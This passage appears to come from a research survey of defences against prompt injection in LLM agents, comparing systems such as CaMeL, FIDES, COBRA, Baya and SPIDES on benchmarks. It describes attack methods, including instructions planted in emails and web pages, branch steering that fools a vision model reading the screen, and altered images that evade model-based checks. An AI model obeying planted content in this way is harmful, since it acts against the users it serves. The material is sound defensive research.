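Repairing code from a public bug report also needs a relaxed rule. A quarantined model can write a patch, but developers rarely know in advance which files they will need to open or which tests will fail, and the patch is untrusted text that will later run as a program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding agent that consults outside documentation. In the paper's safest design, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a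 formal description of the functions it covers, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The agent loses all explanations and examples, which make up most of a bug report. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, doubts that even this design is safe, because a 30-character name can still read like an instruction.

Under the strict rule, an agent cannot carry out the task "Do what this email asks" if the email could contain any request. Relaxing the rule mostly leaves the decision to a person. *Trident*'s own benchmark, ReplanInject, includes three such tasks. When the testers granted every approval request, attacks on these tasks succeeded in 13.9% to 27.8% of runs, depending on the model. Across the whole benchmark, the rate was at most 4.8%.

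ReplanInject also tests the exclusion argument directly, because 43 of its 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs, most of which included an attack. *Trident* attributes this to CaMeL's writing its program before it reads the content, but restrictions on arguments and extraction errors account for many of the failures. In 574 runs, CaMeL's policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. Some of those programs might have failed later anyway.

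### Twenty of AgentDojo's 97 tasks

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand into three groups. In the first, the agent can complete the task with a fixed series of calls and no model has to read untrusted data. In the second, the calls are still fixed, but a quarantined model must read something, for example to summarise it. The third contains the data-dependent tasks. Costa and colleagues report percentages for each environment, which convert to these counts:

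| Environment | Tasks | Fixed calls, nothing to read | Fixed calls, quarantined model reads | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 19 | 19 | 2 (5.0%) |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 (10.0%) |
| Banking | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 (43.8%) |
| Slack | 21 | 4 | 8 | 9 (42.9%) |
| Total | 97 | 26 | 51 | 20 (20.6%) |

*Trident* also gives the total as 20. Counting from the published list of individual tasks gives a slightly higher number because the list contains errors, such as a Slack task that appears in two groups.

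Classifying the tasks takes judgement, because the definition covers every datastore the agent might encounter, while AgentDojo supplies only one starting state for each task. If that were the only datastore considered, every solvable task would count as data-independent. Costa and colleagues therefore had to imagine what else the mailbox or file might have contained, and someone who imagined a wider range of contents would classify more tasks as data-dependent.

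The label also doesn't determine whether an agent can complete the task under the rules. In one of the seven banking tasks, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The FIDES planner could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without violating the policy. Costa and colleagues think it should have read the subject lines, in which case the policy would have blocked the change. In another example, a traveller wants a room at a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The right calls depend on the reviews, but there are only two possibilities, so a planner can prepare for both.

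*SPIDES* (2026), a system that applies information-flow control to web browsers, classifies 15 of its 56 test tasks as data-dependent, a slightly larger share than AgentDojo's. Its agent completed between 92.0% and 98.7% of them on average, depending on the model. Formal guarantees therefore exclude only part of the data-dependent fifth of AgentDojo, namely the tasks for which nobody can list the possible actions beforehand or for which the policy forbids the choice between them.

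Narisetty and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They note that the usual answer is to ask the user, and that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind an agent can perform securely. They call this the deepest open problem for defences outside the model.

### What each design pattern gives up

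Beurer-Kellner and colleagues approach the problem from the developer's side, describing six patterns for building agents and applying them to ten applications. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper does not rank the patterns, but its descriptions suggest an order for five of them, from the one that excludes the most tasks to the one that excludes the fewest.

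| Pattern | What the agent does | Tasks it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Turns a request into one of several predefined calls and never sees the result | Anything that requires a model to read a result |
| Plan-then-execute | Commits to a list of calls, then runs them | Tasks in which one result determines the next call |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to an isolated model, which returns a restricted answer such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into separate judgements about separate documents |
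| Dual LLM | Handles untrusted text through variables and a quarantined model | Tasks in which the planner must read the text to choose its next step |
| Code-then-execute | Writes a program in advance, with branches and loops | Tasks that need actions the planner did not foresee |

Code-then-execute generalises plan-then-execute and is the extreme form of the dual-model pattern, while map-reduce is a special case of that pattern. But plan-then-execute and map-reduce exclude different tasks, so the order is only partial. For example, an agent that must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department can use map-reduce to decide which files to send. Plan-then-execute could not do this, because its list of calls is fixed.

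The sixth pattern, context minimisation, instead protects against instructions hidden in the user's own prompt. It removes the prompt once the agent has turned it into, say, a database query, so that the hidden instructions cannot affect the reply. The agent then cannot give replies that depend on details of the prompt that the query left out.

The case studies show these losses in familiar software, such as an assistant that sorts a downloads folder into categories. With the action-selector pattern, the developer has to write the sorting commands, and the language model adds little. With plan-then-execute, the assistant may commit to finding and moving files, but an injection can still influence which files it moves and where. With map-reduce, a separate isolated model examines each file and picks a category from a list, so a malicious file can affect only its own category.

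The database assistant loses more. Without protection, it can run a query, see that the result does not answer the question, and try another. The protected version can still write a query and chart the result, but no model sees the data, so the assistant cannot judge whether it has found enough to answer the question.

### General-purpose agents and longer plans

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences rely on current language models. Better models and detectors might help, but in their view those improvements will probably remain heuristic. They recommend building agents for particular applications, where a developer can decide in advance what the agent will never need to do.

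In the same paper, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss of usefulness for most uses, provided the plans are flexible enough. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions would depend on untrusted data. Even a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, where the number of messages and their recipients are unknown in advance, fits a plan that loops over a list.

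This is convincing for their own examples, but those are rather well defined. In one, the assistant has to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, which it finds in the user's recent mail. The calls are fixed (read, search, reply), but the sender decides which private information the assistant looks for. *Trident* starts from a looser request, to triage an inbox and handle what is there, and concludes that no planner can write the plan before the mail arrives.

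Foerster and colleagues argue that even an agent operating a computer through its screen meets situations predictable enough to plan for in advance, and their planner writes fallbacks for each. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. They accept that advance planning fails when the untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

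Longer plans also give the attacker more to choose from. Suppose a program goes through five emails and lets a quarantined model pick one of three actions for each. The program then has 3⁵ = 243 possible runs, and whoever writes the emails influences which one happens. None of these runs does much harm if the actions are filing, flagging and archiving. But if one action is a payment to whatever account the email names, control-flow integrity protects very little, even though it still holds. The extreme case is the CaMeL program described earlier, whose loop let a file's author choose the tool calls.

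A planner can cover any task whose possible actions it can list. The guarantee is worth having when the user could tolerate a stranger triggering any action on that list. A general-purpose agent is hard to protect because its list includes everything the user can do.

### What people ask agents to do in 2026

People mostly use agents for work that AgentDojo does not cover. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the same period, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein attributes the rise to general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. These are also the tools whose possible actions are hardest for a developer to list. Downloads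 are an imperfect measure of use because they do not show how often agents call a tool.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how individual customers, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff use the company's Codex agent. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did, according to a model that estimated the times from a small sample. Software work was the largest category, and much of it was debugging, checking changes and understanding existing code, where the next step tends to depend on the last result.

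A single unforeseen step can defeat an advance plan, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. If each step had an independent 5% chance of requiring an action that nobody could have listed, a five-step task would include at least one such action 23% of the time, and a twenty-step task 64% of the time. The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a share measured on short benchmark tasks may not hold for a day's work.

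Outside software, the evidence is older and more mixed. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied requests to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. Productivity made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common individual tasks were help with course exercises, summarising research and editing documents. Many of these tasks produce text for the user and involve no consequential action, so a strict rule would hinder them little. By June 2026, a reporter's account in Axios, *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), described agents that triage email, file expense reports and book hair appointments. Triage is data-dependent almost by definition, while booking an appointment usually requires only a choice among free times.

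None of these studies records whether untrusted content determined the agent's next action. A coding agent that reads a failing test is doing a data-dependent task, but the test may come from the user's own repository, which a deployer could reasonably trust. A deployer has less reason to trust a public issue or a downloaded package, and the usage data does not distinguish these cases.

Benchmark designers have responded by writing harder tasks. *ARGUS* (2026) tests requests too ambiguous for an agent to carry out from the prompt alone. Li and Wen (2026) object in *AgentDyn* that earlier benchmarks lack open-ended tasks and never include third-party instructions that the agent should follow. Their 60 tasks, set in shopping, GitHub and daily life, require the agent to plan as it works. These benchmarks test the exclusion argument better than AgentDojo does but, like AgentDojo, they are not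 samples of real requests. Untrusted content shapes the plan in 96% of ReplanInject's tasks, and 21% of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, but both figures result from the designers' choice of tasks.

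## Computer use as a hard case

Some agents operate a browser or desktop by receiving a screenshot, choosing a mouse or keyboard action, and repeating with a new screenshot. This makes almost every task look data-dependent. To change a font, for example, the agent must find the right menu, and its position depends on which program is open, how large the window is and whether a dialog box is in the way. A planner that is not allowed to see untrusted data cannot view these screenshots, because a screenshot of a web page mixes the site's own buttons with advertisements and strangers' comments.

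Policies are also hard to write. A rule can restrict the recipient in `send_email(to, subject, body)` because that argument means the same thing in every call. But the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what is at those coordinates. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site. Labels don't solve this, because if the agent gets its coordinates from an untrusted screenshot, a rule that requires trusted arguments blocks every click.

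### Planning for an unseen screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting and called the result CaMeL-NOVA. While the planner's program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and returns the coordinates of elements the program asks for. A further model call compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, and answers yes, no or unknown. The program chooses its next branch from that answer. In simplified form, a plan to find a weather forecast might begin like this:

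```
screen = describe_screen("What is open?")
if check(screen, "a weather website is open"):
    box = find("the site's own search box")
    click(box); type("Manchester")
elif check(screen, "a browser is open"):
    focus_address_bar(); type("Manchester monthly forecast")
else:
    icon = find("the browser's icon")
    click(icon)
```

The vision model can answer wrongly, but it cannot add a step, so the agent keeps control-flow integrity. The planner's many fallbacks make its plans far longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo:

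| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend only on the plan's own values | 79.4% | 9.4% |

On AgentDojo, most branches test something like a loop counter. On the desktop, about nine in ten depend on what happens on the screen.

Most web tasks involve cookie notices, failed clicks and uncertainty about whether a browser is already open, so Foerster and colleagues put general advice on handling these in the planner's instructions. With this advice and the checking step, the agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without them. Advance planning works badly when the agent has to explore. One task asks it to browse the natural products database, starting from a drug information site. The link to the database is several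 pages down, under a list of drug categories, and the site's search results do not mention it by name. A person would find it by trying likely links, but the planner has to guess the route in advance.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which chooses one action at a time. Its planner could not branch on a hidden yes-or-no answer, so they let it read those answers. Enough such questions could reveal the whole screen, so they capped how many calls the planner could make and how often it could reuse a variable. This version solved 40 of the 60 tasks within five attempts, and CaMeL-NOVA solved 39. But the FIDES version sends the planner the full history at every step, so it used far more tokens. On 17 tasks, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, with model fees of $76.07, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many, with fees of $5.40.

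### What the OSWorld scores measure

The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Its scripts cannot score 30 of the tasks and count them as passes by default. Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models and improves small open models by "up to 19%". The two figures come from different task sets and different numbers of attempts.

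| Tasks | Vision model | Undefended, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 that undefended Claude had solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%), five attempts |
| All 339 that scripts can score | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%), three attempts |
| All 369, with 30 automatic passes | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%), three attempts |

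The constrained agent solved 57% of the 109 tasks that undefended Claude solved, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Achieving that rate in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt every time, and on a live computer the failed attempts might also have sent messages or changed files. With one attempt, the constrained agent solved 28.4%. This figure slightly understates its performance relative to undefended Claude, which would probably fail some of the 109 tasks on a second run, and the set excludes any task that only the constrained agent could solve. Undefended Claude was also limited to 15 steps, which held it to 37.7% on the full benchmark, compared with a published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

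The 19% gain for small models is the relative increase from 24.4% with one attempt to 29.0% with three, and both scores include the 30 automatic passes. With one attempt each on the 339 scorable tasks, the constrained agent solved 51 and the small model alone solved 60, even though GPT-5 wrote the constrained agent's plans. The choice of planner made a large difference on the 17-task subset, where, with up to five attempts, plans by GPT-5 solved 12 tasks and plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved five.

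### Branch steering

An attacker who cannot change the plan can still deceive the vision model that reads the screen. If a page contains something that resembles an element the plan requires, the model may report it as genuine, and the program then follows a bad branch already in its code. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested their system without CaMeL's policies on arguments because clicks contain nothing for such policies to check.

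The harm depends on the plan. An attacker may need only one false answer, about an element that most plans look for, to send the agent to a page of the attacker's choosing. Diverting a payment requires a plan that already includes a payment, an agent logged in to the bank, and at least two false answers that are consistent with each other.

Foerster and colleagues tried two checks. In the first, another model compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The second added a model from a different company that examined the screenshot. The first check flagged six of ten attacks that placed false content in advertisements, and the second flagged five of ten in a more advanced version. The first raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on three. An attack that used subtly altered images got past both checks, even when the team set them to accept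 many false alarms. Both checks use models to judge untrusted content, so they share the weakness of the injection classifiers that adaptive attackers have beaten.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attack configurations from their benchmark, STEER-Bench. Attackers succeeded 67 times against an ordinary step-by-step agent and 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA, so advance planning gave almost no protection against attacks designed to stay within the plan.

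Their own system, COBRA, keeps the advance plan but checks what a click causes. A click on a web page usually triggers a request that specifies a site, an operation and the values being sent. Before the agent sees anything untrusted, COBRA's planner specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use. Ordinary code then compares every outgoing web request with the limits for the current branch. If the branch allows a payment of $40, the code stops a request to pay $80, regardless of the vision model's output. COBRA applies the same limits to tools that websites offer agents directly.

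COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in STEER-Bench, while 174 succeeded when the team switched off the protection that each one targeted. The same people designed the attacks and the defence, so this is stronger evidence that the parts work as intended than that COBRA would withstand a determined outsider. The planner that writes the limits can also make mistakes. In 30 cases checked against limits written by hand, it got 28 right, made one too strict and one too loose.

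With an approved list of a site's operations, COBRA can distinguish posting a comment from adding an access key. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a benchmark of injections in web pages, restricting sites stopped five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. The list of operations stopped all 19. Two more attacks changed only the wording of a message the plan allowed, and neither method can check wording.

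Some effects never appear in a web request. A checkout may send the item numbers but not the total on the screen, so COBRA relies on the vision model's reading of the price. A desktop program may write straight to the disk, and an email program may send mail through a channel that COBRA does not inspect. For these programs, the agent still has control-flow integrity, but nothing checks where a branch leads.

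Zingrillo and colleagues also measure the loss in completed tasks more fairly. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds callable tools, and allowed up to five attempts.

| Model reading the screen | Undefended | COBRA | Planner in COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) | Kimi K2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) | Claude Sonnet 5 |

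The small model improves only because a much stronger model plans for it. When UI-TARS planned for itself on a subset of 20 tasks, it solved two, compared with four when undefended. With the same model in both roles, COBRA solved 24% fewer tasks with Sonnet 5 and 39% fewer with Kimi K2.5. These runs restricted only which sites the agent could contact. Adding finer checks reduced performance only slightly in a small follow-up, where COBRA repeated 10 of 11 earlier successes.

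Some of the loss comes from committing to one plan. COBRA can instead write five plans, still without seeing the screen, and merge them into one program with more fallbacks. With UI-TARS reading the screen, merging the plans raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

### Browser agents

Web pages are easier to constrain than desktops because software can read their structure as well as their appearance. One option is for agents to call tools instead of clicking. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) examines WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites modeled on real ones, and finds that an agent could plan every task in advance and that 81% of the tasks would not require a model to read the page. The obstacle is that websites rarely offer tools whose effects a planner can know beforehand.

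In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such tools by hand for four WebArena sites. Their agent, Baya, writes a program that uses these tools, tests it on simulated responses, and then runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the planner receives an error message, which must contain no website content, and can rewrite the program up to three times.

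Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three models. A step-by-step agent with the same tools and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. Security did not reduce the overall completion rate in this test, although the step-by-step agents could take at most 30 steps. On the shop administration site, GPT-5.6 Luna did better step by step (89.3%) than with Baya (78.7%). Sometimes the page offers a shorter route. For example, a shopper can click "Reorder", but a program has to find the old order, fill a new cart and enter the delivery details. Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the step-by-step agent with the same tools. These figures exclude the work of building the tools.

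None of 84 attacks made Baya take a step towards the attacker's goal. Chow and colleagues do not try to prevent false content from changing the result of a planned task, for example by making the agent buy a counterfeit. Like other agents that plan in advance, Baya cannot do tasks whose steps come from what it reads. WebArena has no such tasks, so Baya's score on it does not reflect their exclusion.

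Another option lets the planner see the page but hides the parts that outsiders can write. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled placeholders. The agent can then explore and work step by step. When it needs information from a hidden region, it queries a quarantined model, which may return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Planted text therefore cannot reach the planner, but a false answer can still make it choose the wrong item.

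This depends on marking the right regions. People needed 15 to 30 rules per site to mark them. When a language model wrote the rules from the page's structure, with the text removed, it missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. An attacker's text can reach the planner through any element the model misses.

*SPIDES* adds protection for private data. Site operators label each part of a page with its trustworthiness and its permitted readers, and the software hides parts from the planner as FIDES does. Because nobody can tell in advance what a click will do, SPIDES treats every click, page visit and form submission as a consequential action on any site where the user may have an account, and requires a trusted context for it. On other sites, an action can leak data but cannot use the user's account, so SPIDES allows it either in a trusted context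 or if the site is permitted to read everything being sent.

The *SPIDES* tests assumed that an attacker controls the output of any model that has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded against content masking, depending on the model. Between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, a system from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) that controls the flow of data between websites. SOPGuard does not stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of harmless tasks, with help from a simulated user who judged every approval request correctly. SPIDES reads the page's structure instead of screenshots, so it does not extend to ordinary desktop programs.

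All of these browser designs except SOPGuard work best when website owners describe their pages or operations for agents. Zingrillo and colleagues doubt that all owners will do so, because some earn their money from advertisements shown to human visitors.

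## How much work constrained agents complete

AgentDojo's office tasks are easier to constrain than desktop tasks because the agent calls named tools and seldom has to explore. Agents still complete fewer tasks under enforcement, partly because of label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the rules block most of what the agent tries to do next. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that everything derived from data with a sensitive label also carries that label. Untrusted labels spread in the same way, and the labels remain unless someone deliberately relabels the data.

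### One untrusted read

Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent on restaurants in March, and in the same request tells it to send £40 to their sister and £600 to their landlord, giving both account numbers. The agent uses the basic planner, which puts every result straight into its conversation, and the rule allows payments only from a trusted context.

| Step | Tool call | Context before the call | Outcome |
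|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the balance | Trusted | Runs; the result is trusted |
| 2 | Read March's transactions | Trusted | Runs; the descriptions are untrusted |
| 3 | Pay the sister £40 | Untrusted | Refused |
| 4 | Pay the landlord £600 | Untrusted | Refused |

The agent needs the descriptions to pick out the restaurants, but outsiders can write descriptions. The context therefore stays untrusted after step 2, and the agent can make no more payments in that run, even though nobody has attacked it and the user typed both account numbers. It would have finished the whole request if it had made the payments first. FIDES can finish the request in either order because it keeps the descriptions in variables and a quarantined model can add up the restaurant bills.

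### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues measured this loss in 2025 with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs. The last column averages the four environments with equal weight.

| Planner | Rules | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
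| Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With the rules on, FIDES completed about 8 points more than the basic planner did, but about 34 points less than the basic planner did with no rules. The weighting matters somewhat because the workspace has 40 of the 97 tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 11 points and the loss about 30.

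The 8-point gain is the relevant figure for a company that has already decided to enforce the rules and needs to know which planner performs best under them. If the company is still deciding whether to enforce any rules, the 34-point loss is the relevant figure.

That loss is measured against an unprotected agent that sends money and mail without anyone checking, and in many products such an agent would complete less on its own. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* notes that real agents often ask the user first, as GitHub Copilot does in Visual Studio Code for anything beyond reading. With GPT-5, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 35.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking, compared with 57.1% for FIDES.

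Attacks also narrow the gap in task completion between constrained and unconstrained agents. When Costa and colleagues added prompt injections, the average completion rate of the basic planner without rules fell from 84.3% to 72.0%, presumably because the planted text diverted it from the user's task. FIDES with its rules on stayed at about 50%.

The basic planner did better than FIDES under the rules only in the travel environment. Many travel tasks use tools that the rules allow even in an untrusted context, provided no private data reaches a new reader. The rules therefore did not reduce how many travel tasks the basic planner completed, while GPT-4o struggled with FIDES's variables.

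Those struggles account for most of FIDES's loss overall. Replacing the basic planner with FIDES cost about 24 points before any rule applied, and switching the rules on cost another 10 or 11. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, the proportions were reversed:

| Planner | Rules | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
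| Basic | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

FIDES's lead over the basic planner under the rules doubled to 16 points, and its deficit against the unprotected agent shrank to 23. The change of planner accounted for only 6 of those 23 points, and the rules accounted for the other 17.

Costa and colleagues expect an ideal model in FIDES to complete every data-independent task. Those tasks make up about 56% of the banking set and 57% of the Slack set, so o1 nearly reached the expected limit in both. It fell about 30 points short in the workspace set and 22 points short in the travel set. The limit is approximate because agents occasionally pass a data-dependent task by guessing.

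### CaMeL and Randori on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with Randori, the test agent they wrote in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times without an attack, for 48 runs per cell. Randori's label checks are always on. The researchers also tested a version whose planner could not endorse untrusted data.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 | Qwen3.7-plus |
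|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 (66.7%) | 34 (70.8%) | not run |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 (37.5%) | 18 (37.5%) | not run |
| Randori | 36 (75.0%) | 31 (64.6%) | 36 (75.0%) |
| Randori, no endorsement | not run | 26 (54.2%) | 30 (62.5%) |

Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies reduced the number of tasks it completed by 44% with GPT-5.2 and 47% with MiMo. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off.

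This is weaker evidence for Randori's design than it appears from the table. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Endorsement explains part of Randori's advantage, since in three of the banking tasks the agent must read a file and then take an action that requires trusted data. But with MiMo, Randori without endorsement still beat CaMeL by 17 points. The missing policies or chance may explain that gap. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence interval around CaMeL's 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%.

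### Models that mishandle hidden data

A constrained agent can fail because the rules forbid the task, the model handles hidden data badly, or a label is stricter than necessary. Costa and colleagues read FIDES's failed GPT-4o runs and judged that most were intended refusals. But FIDES's scores fell so much even with the rules off that the model's own mistakes seem to have mattered more, although some runs probably had both problems.

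Some of these mistakes were simple. GPT-4o confused variable names and passed the wrong one to a tool. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the planner made an unnecessary call to list all channels. Channel names are untrusted in that environment, so the call made the context untrusted too. GPT-4o was also inconsistent at writing good questions for the quarantined model.

Other difficulties arise because the planner has little information in advance. CaMeL's planner has to write code that parses a tool's result before seeing one, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions do not give the format of the results. Like CaMeL's designers before them, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to every description before either version of CaMeL completed a reasonable number of tasks. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once. Randori's planner has a different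 difficulty, because it writes in a language that no model was trained on and that lacks ordinary error handling.

Better models have largely removed this cause of failure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, published in February 2026, tested four OpenAI models on AgentDojo. The "rules off" columns count every action that broke a rule as if someone had approved it. Prudentia is the paper's policy-aware version of FIDES.

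| Model | Basic, rules off | FIDES, rules off | FIDES, rules on | Prudentia, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 56.3 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 64.3 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 75.7 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES's completion rate was 16 points lower than the basic planner's even when no actions were blocked. With GPT-5, it was almost 7 points higher. Enforcing the rules lowered FIDES's completion rate by 6 points with GPT-4o and by 22 with GPT-5. The loss is larger with a stronger model because a weaker one often fails before it reaches an action that the rules would block.

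Prudentia shows that planning can avoid many of these refusals. Under the same rules as FIDES, it completed 72.7% of tasks with GPT-5 and no human approvals, about the same as the unprotected basic agent. The gain comes mostly from leaving variables closed when the task doesn't require the planner to read them. Such planning needs a capable model, since Prudentia did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o. It also cost more with that model, averaging 3.9 cents per banking task, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for the basic planner with label checks.

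CaMeL's losses also shrank with better models in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, though less completely.

### Tasks the rules forbid

If every way to complete a task breaks a rule, no model can complete it, however capable, unless the checker misses the violation. FIDES refuses banking tasks that say "follow the instructions in this file" for this reason. When an allowed route does exist, a more capable model may find it where a weaker one overlooked it, as Prudentia did.

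*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports results from newer models for CaMeL and the paper's own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. ELBA's agents write short programs in Haskell, and a type checker examines each one before it runs. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read data and then write more code in response. It can also hand untrusted data to a subagent that may call tools, but after reading the data the subagent has no more authority than the data's source. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

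| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Across the four models, the policies cut CaMeL's completion rate from 73% to 24% and ELBA's from 76% to 44%. The results barely changed when Zhou and colleagues switched between CaMeL's normal and strict modes. ELBA's flexibility made it slower, at about three times CaMeL's running time.

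These losses are much larger than Prudentia's, for at least two reasons. Slack is the hardest environment apart from banking, with nine data-dependent tasks out of 21, whereas Prudentia's score covers all four environments. Prudentia also ran under the looser rule for messages that Costa and colleagues had used for FIDES. CaMeL completed at most six Slack tasks, although twelve do not depend on the data, so data dependence alone cannot explain its result. Its policies probably blocked some tasks that an agent could have planned in advance.

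In the same experiment, all four models resisted all 105 of the benchmark's standard attacks with the policies off, so enforcement prevented nothing in that test. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a successful attacker by making ELBA's subagents obey the planted text whenever they received it. Between 16% and 42% of injections achieved the attacker's goal with the policies off, depending on the model, and none did with them on. ELBA still completed 40% to 48% of the users' tasks with the policies on, compared with 67% to 76% without them. The policies are therefore worth the lost tasks only to someone who expects attackers to find injections that the model obeys.

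### Labels that are stricter than necessary

FIDES labels a model's output with the join of the labels of everything the model was given, whether or not the model used it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this is wrong in ordinary software, based on calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 groups of related repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. Under FIDES's rule, the labels of those inputs would still count toward the output's label.

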